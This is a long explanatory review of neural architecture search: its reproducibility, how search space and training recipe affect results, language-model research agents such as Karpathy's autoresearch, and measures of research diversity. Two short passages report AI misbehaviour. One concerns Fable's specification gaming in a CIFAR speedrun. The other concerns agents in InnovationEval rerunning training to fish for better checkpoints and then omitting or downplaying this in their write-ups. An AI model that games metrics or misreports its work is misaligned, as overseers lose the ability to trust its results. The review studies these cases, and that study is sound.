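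In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimated that evaluating one candidate architecture on CIFAR-10 takes four hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with shared weights. Sharing weights makes a search about 300 times faster than full training, but it helps only if candidates rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as with their own.

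### Random search as a rival

The papers that introduced ENAS and DARTS had compared them with random searches of between one and 24 networks. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, which was enough to try more than 700 networks on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. They also tested random search with shared weights. Their second task was predicting text, which they scored by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve.

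| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as DARTS's inventors had run it | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Random search came close to DARTS without clearly beating it. Random search led on text at first, but lost that lead when a second run with new seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5. On images, DARTS stayed slightly ahead. Li and Talwalkar chose among candidates on CIFAR-10 partly by test error, but they did the same for DARTS, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual scores.

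Human designs were also competitive on text. One hand-designed network reached 54.4, although it had an improved output layer that would probably have helped the searched networks too. Tuning the hyperparameters of an ordinary LSTM gave 56.3, equal to the score originally published for ENAS.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) set the search methods an easier test. They ran each method ten times and compared the results with networks drawn at random, one per run, with no selection. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy. Three of the four search methods did better, but the best averaged only 96.86%, and the fourth did worse. On text, the random networks did better on average than two of the three methods tested.

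Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause in a space of 423,624 networks whose true accuracies were already known. ENAS had a 7% chance of beating a random search with the same budget, and DARTS had a 24% chance. Sharing weights had distorted the ranking of candidates, and the rank correlation between their scores with shared weights and with their own weights was only about 0.2. When the researchers gave ENAS the true accuracies instead, its chance of beating random search rose to 90%, so part of its poor performance came from scoring candidates with shared weights.

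### Results that others could not repeat

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Six came with the search code, but none came with the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 results exactly. Most reported only the best network, presumably from a single search.

A result can fail this strict test and still be correct. Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS and got an error of 2.78%, close to the published 2.76%. But they could not match the published perplexity of 56.3 for ENAS, even when they trained the exact network its inventors had reported. DARTS's inventors had measured a perplexity of 58.6 for the same network.

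Precomputed benchmarks, such as the table of 15,625 image networks that Chen and colleagues used, later made such checks much easier, because researchers can simulate a search by looking up the scores. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) points out that this needs only an ordinary processor. But a simulated search can't find anything new. Týbl and Neumann (2025) note in *Universal Neural Architecture Space* that anyone can already look up the best network in the table, and that these spaces are usually small and built from one repeated cell.

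### How much the space and the training recipe contributed

Search methods often came with their own search spaces and training recipes, so a high score could come from any of the three. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated them by comparing each method with random networks from the same space, trained with the same recipe. They calculated

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy after search − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks.

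Yang and colleagues tested eight architecture search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 cases, the networks a method found were worse than the average random network. Only one method beat the average random network on all five datasets. The methods may have been at a disadvantage on four of the datasets, because Yang and colleagues kept the settings that the inventors had tuned on CIFAR-10.

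On CIFAR-10, search improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe shifted it by more than three. The fullest recipe combined longer training, more types of data augmentation and wider layers. With it, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy, the average was 97.03% and the best was 97.56%. A search that always found the best of them would have gained only about half a point over picking one at random. Retraining a network with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39, so some of the differences between the networks came from the seed.

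Yang and colleagues also replaced the operations with a deliberately poor selection, including some very large filters, and average accuracy fell by 0.18 points. They concluded that the human-designed cell layout mattered more than the operations the search chose. By Stirling's measure, a space like this one adds little diversity, because its networks are numerous but very similar.

### What search produced

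Architecture search found good small networks. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, a network found by evolutionary search had 2.8 million weights and an error of 2.55% on CIFAR-10, while a hand-designed network with an error of 2.56% had 26.2 million weights. Some of the saving came from the search space, since random search with early stopping found a network with 2.2 million weights and an error of 3.03%.

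EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, is the best-known product of this work. A search chose a small base network from blocks that people had designed for mobile phones. Tan and Le then enlarged it by a fixed rule. For each size φ, they multiplied the depth by 1.2^φ, the width by 1.1^φ and the height and width of the input image by 1.15^φ. The amount of computation grows with

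depth × width² × resolution²,

so each increase of one in φ multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le found the three numbers with a small grid search. The result was a family of networks for different computing budgets, and it became a standard choice for classifying images.

Researchers disagree about whether to credit EfficientNet to search. Týbl and Neumann count it among the hand-made designs. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* lists EfficientNet's scaling space as an architecture search space, but adds that searching such a space could equally be called hyperparameter tuning, because the structure stays fixed. According to the same survey, search has already overtaken the best human designs on many tasks, while Týbl and Neumann know of no novel network from search that clearly beats the popular hand-made ones. Both claims can be true, since a search can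 outperform human designs by improving a familiar one.

Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues used automated trials to study whole design spaces rather than to find a single best network. They trained a random sample of networks from each space and compared the spaces by the share of networks whose error fell below each threshold. In 2020, they used this method to narrow a broad space step by step, keeping the restrictions that did not make the sample worse. They found that good networks widen with depth at a roughly constant rate, and used this rule to define a family called RegNet. This gave people a design principle they could understand and reuse, which critics of score-chasing had found missing from automated search.

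Searches over small programs started from simpler parts. AutoML-Zero, for example, built learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and mostly rediscovered known techniques. Ericsson and colleagues say it took several thousand processors running for days, which they consider far too much computation for mainstream use. Its programs did not enter general use.

Lion, a training algorithm that Google researchers published in 2023, came from a similar search that started from AdamW. Apart from weight decay, it moves every weight by the same distance at each step, and it chooses the direction using only the sign of a running average of the gradients. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. Google's researchers reported using it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Lion is one of the algorithms that lost most of their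 claimed advantage when compared with a well-tuned AdamW. Muon, which did start to displace AdamW, was designed by people.

The most widely used product of search may be an *activation function*, one of the simple non-linear functions inside a network. In 2017, Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for such functions and selected one they called Swish, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where β is a constant or a learned value. Many large language models now use a version of it. Other researchers had already proposed the β = 1 case by hand, so the search did more to popularise the function than to discover it.

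### Searching for variety as well as score

Quality-diversity search returns the best design in each of several groups. It uses an *archive* in which each solution has a score and a description of its behaviour (*AutoQD*, 2025).

The program alters a design from an archive with ten groups based on memory use, trains the new network and measures how much memory it needs. The program then compares the new network's accuracy only with that of the one already in the same group. A network with 91% accuracy that needs 5 megabytes would stay in the archive even if one in another group reached 94% with 50 megabytes, and the program could later develop the smaller network further.

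The variety depends on how the researcher defines the groups. Suppose the ten groups hold ten convolutional networks of different sizes, each at a distance of 0.1 from the others. Their 45 pairs give a Stirling's D of 45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.045. An archive split evenly between convolutional networks and transformers, at a distance of 0.4, would score 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 with only two entries. Finding different kinds of network therefore requires groups based on structure, such as the share of layers that use attention, and a search space that contains those kinds. *AutoQD* generates the descriptions used for grouping automatically, but for programs that control movement, not for network designs.

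### Wider spaces

Ericsson and colleagues built a search space that includes convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. They wrote it as a grammar, a set of rules for expanding a symbol into smaller parts. One rule replaces a module with two modules in a row, and another splits the data into branches and merges them again. The expansion ends in basic operations such as a linear layer. To alter a network, the search program picks a part at random and regenerates it from the rules.

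They compared search methods on eight varied tasks, including images, language and chess. The scores for the DARTS space come from an earlier study.

| Search | Space | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network) | – | 72.6% |
| Random search | DARTS | 80.4% |
| PC-DARTS, a more elaborate method | DARTS | 80.3% |
| Random search | einspace | 59.8% |
| Evolution from random networks | einspace | 74.7% |
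| Evolution from ResNet-18 | einspace | 78.2% |

In the DARTS space, the more elaborate method did no better than random search. In the wide space, evolution beat random search by 15 points, but the best result there was still about two points below that of random search in the narrow DARTS space.

One task accounts for that gap. On CIFARTile, a harder version of CIFAR-10 that suits convolutional networks, random search in the DARTS space scored 90.7% and evolution from ResNet-18 scored 60.7%. On the other seven tasks, evolution from ResNet-18 averaged 80.7%, against 78.9% for random search in the DARTS space. The wide space had its largest advantage on the language task, where convolutional designs are a poor fit. Narrow spaces do well when their designers have chosen a family of architectures that suits the task.

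Týbl and Neumann went further with a space in which every block of the network can have a different structure. Their search found a network that reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the 80.9% reached by the best network from an earlier transformer-only space, trained in the same way. They also report that their network beat leading hand-designed networks of similar size. But their space still fixes the overall outline of the network, with four stages between an opening section and a final classifier.

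Wide spaces take more computation to search, because good networks are rarer in them. Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues (2025), in *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces*, trained models to predict how well a design would perform and used them to discard weak candidates before training those candidates, which made searches faster and improved the final results. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had a language model write a new space for each task and used a conventional search to explore it. This method beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks.

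Even a space as wide as einspace cannot express networks that process a sequence with a repeated calculation, so no search in it could find one. In narrow spaces like that of DARTS, the space and the training recipe determine nearly all of the score. The search method has far more influence in wider spaces, but the most successful searches began with a human design. When Ericsson and colleagues started the search from ResNet-18, it improved on that network on all eight tasks and gave better results than evolution from random networks on seven of them.

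## Language-model agents that propose and run the experiments

Research agents can go beyond the search spaces that people define, because they edit the training code itself. In 2026, several groups tested how well agents use this freedom. Their results need dates and model names, because the models improved quickly that year.

### One file, five minutes, keep or revert

Karpathy's program, called *autoresearch*, has three main files. One prepares the text and measures the score, and the agent may not touch it. Another holds the whole training program for a small language model, about 630 lines of code, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The agent then repeats these steps:

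1. It reads the instructions, the current training code and the results so far.
2. It chooses a change and edits the training file.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor.
4. It reads the score on held-out text.
5. If the score has improved, it saves the new code as the starting point for the next change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

The score is *bits per byte*, which measures how much information the model would need, on average, to fill in each byte of text it has not seen. A model that predicts better needs fewer bits. The measure does not depend on how a model divides text into pieces, so the agent can redesign the model and still get a comparable score. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* praises the fixed time limit for also keeping results comparable, since a new architecture and a new batch size both get five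 minutes. But the limit favours designs that learn fast at the start, so a larger network that would score better after a day of training can easily score worse after five minutes.

The agent's 700 experiments produced 20 improvements. According to Kahn, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

Luck would have produced some improvements anyway. Suppose that no change has any effect, that scores differ only by chance, and that the agent keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. The k-th run is the best yet with probability 1/k, so 700 useless changes would on average lead to

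1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

kept changes. Karpathy's agent kept 20, so luck probably does not explain most of them, though it could explain several. The gain on the larger model is better evidence because nobody selected the changes on that model. Other early reports are harder to judge. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, announced a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on a company model, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that such reports favour successes and rarely show how much human effort would have achieved the same thing.

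Karpathy rejected the claim that he had rediscovered automated tuning. He called older architecture search "totally useless by comparison" because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

With a program like this, the researcher leaves the settings to the agent and chooses the metric, the data and the time limit. They also write instructions on what the agent should try, what it must leave alone and when it should stop. Karpathy suggested comparing different instructions by how fast they lead to progress, so the instructions can be tuned too. He expects large laboratories to have many agents tune small models and pass the best ideas up to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges".

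People still contribute a good deal. When OpenAI had its model GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, a researcher wrote a prompt that covered the training configurations, the choice of processors, the launch scripts and the checks on the finished run (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*).

### Agents against classical search

In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested the charge of rediscovery directly in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training code, including network depth and several learning rates. They gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time, in five-minute runs, and ran the whole comparison with three random seeds.

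Two of the classical methods are TPE and CMA-ES. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, models which settings are common among good trials and rare among the others, and tries more of those. CMA-ES draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly shifts and reshapes towards the ones that scored well. Lower scores in the table are better, and Karpathy's starting configuration scored about 0.991. Many configurations crashed because they needed too much memory.

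| Method | Language model | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent choosing values for the 14 hyperparameters | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing the code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing the code | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.9826 | 3% |
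| Agent editing the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with a language model) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

The agent that could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters did worse than random search and barely moved from the starting configuration. With each hyperparameter's range scaled to length 1, its choices had an average standard deviation of 0.035, compared with 0.196 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. Variety alone did not help, though. Another method, which uses a language model to predict scores, varied its configurations almost as widely as random search did, but nearly half of its trials ran out of memory.

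Agents with strong enough models did much better when they could edit the code. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights made no progress this way, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote code that failed in about nine trials out of ten. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the best classical method. However, its score was only 0.0002 behind TPE's, and each method's results varied between seeds by about ten times that much, so it is fairer to call the result a tie.

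Centaur was the hybrid that came first. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but on 30% of trials the language model sees the proposal, the centre and shape of the search distribution, and the recent results, and may overrule the proposal, which it nearly always does. In one case it replaced batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 with 64 and 131,072, which suit the hardware, and switched the network to a form of attention that needs less memory. The Gaussian distribution that CMA-ES samples from contains no such knowledge. When Ferreira and colleagues let the Qwen3.5-27B model decide 80% of trials, the score fell back to 0.9902, almost the same as at the start of the search.

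Two other groups found that agents and classical search work well together. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, used a language model to write changes to Karpathy's code and a Bayesian surrogate model to estimate which changes were worth running. The combination reduced bits per byte 2.4 times as much as the language model alone did.

Jeong and colleagues published their version, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, in July 2026. The agent designs a network, studies the scores and tries again, for up to 160 trials. It then turns its best network into a scaffold with replaceable parts and writes several alternatives for each part. An ordinary evolutionary search tries combinations of the parts for up to 160 more trials. Over ten repetitions on six tasks, the second stage significantly improved the results on three. For example, the error in predicting the results of chess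 games fell from 36.6% to 34.6%. On the other three tasks, the average error rose slightly.

In that comparison, the evolutionary search had 160 trials that the agent did not. Jeong and colleagues therefore also let the agent continue alone for the same total number of trials. Switching to ordinary search still did better in several cases, but not all. They attribute this to the agent proposing each network as a fresh idea, while evolutionary search systematically tests how parts work together.

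The results may differ for newer models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which each model could use 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Anthropic's Fable cut it to 1.83 with a new way of reducing the resolution of its data. Some of Fable's other claimed gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work. Nobody has yet repeated Ferreira and colleagues' comparison with a model as strong as Fable.

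Agents have also beaten human tuning on a task with a clear score. In an Anthropic experiment, the task was to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents were free to invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones, so the gap reflects more than skill at tuning.

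### Where independent runs end up

An agent that can write any code might still keep trying similar things. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-5.6-terra agent eight times on one programming contest problem, from the same starting state. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run stopped improving for long stretches, and more compute did not close the gaps between their scores.

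To see what the runs had tried, Cai and colleagues showed a language model many sets of three solutions and asked which of two was more like the third. They used the answers to draw a map that places similar solutions close together. Each run's solutions mostly stayed in one area of the map, and the eight runs fell into five such groups, which Cai and colleagues call *idea basins*. The map is reasonably reliable, since across five tasks it matched 85% of held-back similarity judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of groups is less certain, because the grouping method requires someone to choose it.

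Their remedy, *fork-and-flush*, interrupts a run at fixed points. At each one, four copies of the agent receive all the files produced so far but none of the conversation, and each works alone for a while. The best copy carries on and the others stop. Cai and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks, in runs that cost about $60 to $1,000. They rescaled each task's scores so that 0 is the low end and 1 the high end. At equal cost, one long run averaged 0.47, the best of four shorter runs 0.54, and fork-and-flush 0.78.

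Clearing the conversation alone accounts for less than half of that gain. On the 11 cheaper tasks, a single run averaged 0.45, compared with 0.55 with clearing alone, 0.57 with copies alone, and 0.71 with both. Clearing also doesn't guarantee a new direction. On a puzzle about packing shapes, one of the four fresh copies moved to a different group of solutions, while the other three stayed where they were, presumably because the old files still influenced them.

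Only one of the 13 tasks involved designing a neural network. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to find the smallest image classifier that reached a given accuracy. One long run averaged 0.43, the best of four short runs averaged 0.56, and fork-and-flush averaged 0.57. On this task, nearly all the improvement over one long run came from starting four times. A researcher who reports a single agent run has sampled one group of ideas, and a rerun might produce a different kind of model.

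Using different language models can widen the range of designs further, but only on some problems. When Jeong and colleagues gave three Claude models the chess task, Sonnet 4.6 designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, Opus 4.6 a transformer, and Haiku 4.5 a convolutional network. On a problem about fluid flow through a porous material, all three chose the same specialised design, a Fourier neural operator, which processes its input as a mixture of waves. If many research groups used these agents on the fluid problem, they would publish much the same model.

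### The keep-or-revert rule

The rule for accepting changes can narrow a search regardless of what the agent proposes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 processor-hours improving an unusual image transformer. Its attention connects the features of an image instead of its regions, so standard recipes did not apply. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time, and kept an idea only if it improved on the best network so far. The August 2026 paper does not name the language model.

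On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The agent's first idea, adding a small feedforward network to each attention block, brought 21.4 of those 27 points, or about 80% of the gain. Ordinary transformers already have this network, so the agent had mostly repaired an omission in the starting design. The size of that first gain therefore reflects the weak start as much as the way agents search.

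Progress then slowed. Nine of the first 13 ideas worked, but only six of the next 29 did, and those six added an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept proposing plausible small changes and did not switch to a different kind of idea until people intervened.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame this caution mainly on the rule of keeping only what improves the current best, which is known as *greedy hill-climbing*. Suppose the current network scores 95.0%, change A alone gives 94.8%, change B alone gives 94.6%, and both together give 95.8%. An agent that tests one change at a time will discard each and never find the combination. The rule also prevents it from developing two different designs side by side.

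They attribute some of the caution to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made safe proposals for several turns, although the rule would have allowed another bold one. On ImageNet, it found a good new attention block and then tried five minor variations on it, all of which failed. Meanwhile, it recommended in its notes a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family". It kept two of its 18 ideas on ImageNet, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%.

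The evidence that the keep-or-revert rule causes these habits is weak. Safdar and Saadeldin observed one run, and they graded the causes of each habit by judgement instead of testing other rules. Their main evidence is that the share of ideas involving new code rose from 5% to 76% when they gave the agent access to research papers. But they also let it edit code and asked for new mechanisms at the same time, and the rule stayed in force throughout. The rise shows that an agent's instructions strongly affect what it tries, but it is little evidence about the rule. Cai and colleagues' agents had no such rule and could submit any solution, and they still settled into narrow groups.

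People also supplied some of the variety. Before the ImageNet phase, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent a list of five possible directions, and its proposals included versions of all five. They recommend developing several designs at once and requiring a bold idea at regular intervals. The copying step in fork-and-flush is close to the first suggestion, and it helped.

Another approach is to plan the variety explicitly. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's ideas into clusters and divides the budget between promising and neglected ones. On ten engineering and model-building tasks, it beat the strongest earlier system by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other. The paper also works out when it helps to explore more directions, which the formula for the chance that random trials hit a target can illustrate. When half of all directions are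 good, five directions include at least one good one 97% of the time, so trying more adds little. When only one in 20 is good, five directions include a good one 23% of the time and ten do so 40% of the time, so exploring more of them is worthwhile.

### Redesigning or tuning

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than adjust numbers. This matters because adjusting numbers alone would add little to the variety of models. In the March 2026 study, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro directed 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture only 6%.

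That figure measures how much the options differed, and people had chosen those options. The agents picked from six pretrained networks for extracting features from video, five ways of combining the features over time and four ways of summarising them. Only one of the six networks was made for video rather than still images, and all of the top 100 experiments used it. Architecture will always look decisive when one option is excellent and several are poor. In the DARTS space, where the options were much alike, the training recipe mattered more than the network.

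Li describes the winning combination as one that no human had proposed. However, a random trial has a one in six chance of including the video network, so 50 random trials would include it about eight times. Li's random search did find it, and reached 0.965 after 50 trials, against 0.985 for the agents. The agents searched more efficiently, but random search could cover the same space.

There are other reasons for caution. An automatic sweep expanded each set of three to five proposals into about 25 configurations, so the agents wrote no more than a fifth of the candidates themselves. Much of the improvement over the 27 days came from fixing four bugs. The reported scores are also inconsistent, as one table gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, while another gives scores above 0.98 after only 50 experiments. Li also publishes Orze, the software that ran the study, so has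 an interest in the result.

Jeong and colleagues ran a cleaner test. For each of six tasks, they took the first network their agent had proposed and gave the agent 160 trials to tune only the training recipe. In a separate run, the agent could use the 160 trials to change the network as well. On a puzzle made from tiled photographs, tuning the recipe lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while allowing changes to the network lowered it to 11.2%. Allowing these changes gave better results on five of the six tasks. The agent was not choosing from a predefined list of networks, so it did search over architectures, though it found new arrangements of familiar parts.

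### Research without a ready-made score

Karpathy's loop needs a number that goes down when the model improves. Much research begins without such a number, or with one that is easily improved without real progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. They chose a recent human invention, a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked agents to come up with something as good. The agents had never seen the paper and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of processor time.

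GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. Its method was much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Most of the idea seems to have come from the model's existing knowledge of earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no gain.

By the time Owen and Bye published in October 2026, newer models were available, but these had probably seen the paper describing the technique during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so having the idea was not enough, and implementing it was a separate obstacle. The test covers only one invention, and the results could be different for another.

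Agents also struggled with two research questions from unpublished conference papers. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment from July 2026 in which frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write their own papers on the same questions. The original researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The engineering worked, but the agents made little progress on the questions.

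*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents fell short partly because they proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. According to AI as Normal Technology, they also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Dropping ideas this early matters for diversity, because an early test that wrongly rejects a good idea does more damage than a lack of ideas. Classical search has the same weakness when it gives up too soon on configurations that start slowly.

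In the largest experiment of this kind, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues report it in a preprint, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents posted studies to a shared server, discussed them in chat rooms and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies involved experiments with small language models.

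The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on *continual learning* (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 conference papers on the same subject. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest baseline in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

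Part of this gap comes from selection, because the human papers had passed reviewers who look for novelty and the agents' studies had not been reviewed. In another comparison, with 202 human preprints from the same months, two Gemini models scored the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. Those judges were also language models, and might have the same biases as the agents about what counts as new. The true gap is probably between the two results.

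The same researchers tested what happens when agents can see each other's scores. In controlled trials, the agents converged on whichever approach scored best early on instead of exploring others. A shared leaderboard could therefore undermine Karpathy's hope of imitating "a research community" by making many agents behave more like a single agent.

### Logs and write-ups

Critics of hypotheses invented after the results have long wanted researchers to write down their hypotheses before running experiments, and agents could do this. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to record its reason for each idea, the papers behind it and the planned change before each run, and add the result afterwards, even when the idea failed. Few human researchers keep such a complete account of their tuning.

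An agent can keep a good log and still write a misleading paper. In InnovationEval, both agents reran almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually give a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own. This is the familiar problem of reporting the best of n trials without reporting n, except that here an agent chose n. Owen and Bye could correct the scores because they had the full transcripts.

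Among the 936 agents, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. But the agents interpreted null results poorly. In 68% of the abstracts with a null result, they treated it as proof that no effect existed.

Checking worked best when someone ran the code. Agents that reviewed only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When one editor turned 276 reviewer criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion.

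## Whether published models have become less diverse and whether search is the cause

If automated search has narrowed or widened the range of models, the change should be visible in what researchers publish and release. Several groups have looked for it, mostly by counting topics or keywords and sometimes by counting architectures, and the two methods have given different results.

### Topics and keywords

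The best-known measurement of diversity comes from Klinger and colleagues, who analysed the 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They took the papers filed under four AI categories and added papers from other fields that used the same technical vocabulary unusually often. A program sorted the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers dropped 193 that were too common or too short to interpret. They treated each remaining topic as a kind, counted two topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers, and applied a measure of balance along with Weitzman's measure and Stirling's formula.

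Measured by balance or by Stirling's formula, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. Weitzman's measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, mostly levelled off earlier. The pattern was much the same with another topic model, with papers chosen by citation links, and with samples of 1,000 papers from each year, which kept the recent boom from dominating. Most of these results show a plateau and only some versions show a decline, although the paper's title uses the word "narrowing".

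In random samples of papers from after 2015, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Klinger and colleagues then compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each had published. Companies' research still looked less diverse on most measures, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. The organisations with the least diverse research included Google and Microsoft, but also Stanford and MIT. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average, so companies may influence what other researchers work on, though the study did not test this.

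The study's main limitation is that it counts topics, not algorithms. A paper on translation and a paper on medical scans belong to different topics even if both use the same transformer. Deep learning spread to many new applications after 2012, which would raise this measure even if every application used the same kind of network.

Later studies extend the period but share this weakness. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year it calculated the Gini coefficient of keyword use, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, even when deep learning took off in 2012, and then rose from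 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025.

That is a clear change, but it concerns computer science as a whole. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years, which can concentrate computer science's vocabulary even if AI research is as varied as before. Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who moved between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 53.8% of the moves ended in AI, so more researchers moved into AI than out of it. Within AI, new terms appeared faster than in the rest of computer science and fewer died out, which suggests more variety.

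Word-based measures of diversity can also pick up changes in writing style. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers in several fields. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of the apparent narrowing in health and life sciences. In computer science, papers have grown more alike in topic, which the researchers attribute to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics hardly changed.

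*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics, of which 45 were growing, 71 were stable and 34 were shrinking. It suggests that the rise of deep learning overshadowed some other topics, in line with Klinger and colleagues' finding. But the study measures each topic by its share of the total, so some topics must shrink whenever others grow.

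### Architectures in papers and code

A more direct method is to count the kinds of network that papers use. *Citations Are Late* (2026) does this for 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from nothing to 47%. Transformers replaced recurrent networks as the dominant design, but the leading family's share was nearly the same in 2016 and 2022. The balance within language research therefore changed little, although this shift is usually described as convergence.

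The larger change came from the transformer's spread to other fields. In *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 55,997 public code repositories that use PyTorch, a deep learning library. They extracted the modules, the blocks of code that make up networks, and looked for copies, ignoring differences in variable names and numerical values. The most copied modules were simple functions in 2017, parts of convolutional networks from 2018 to 2020, and mostly parts of transformers from 2021 to 2024.

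To measure how widely a copied module spreads, they sorted repositories into seven areas, such as vision and language, and calculated

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of a module's copies in area k. H is zero if all the copies are in one area. The average rose from 0.157 in 2017 to 0.485 in 2024. With natural logarithms, that is like going from a 96:4 split between two areas to roughly 80:20.

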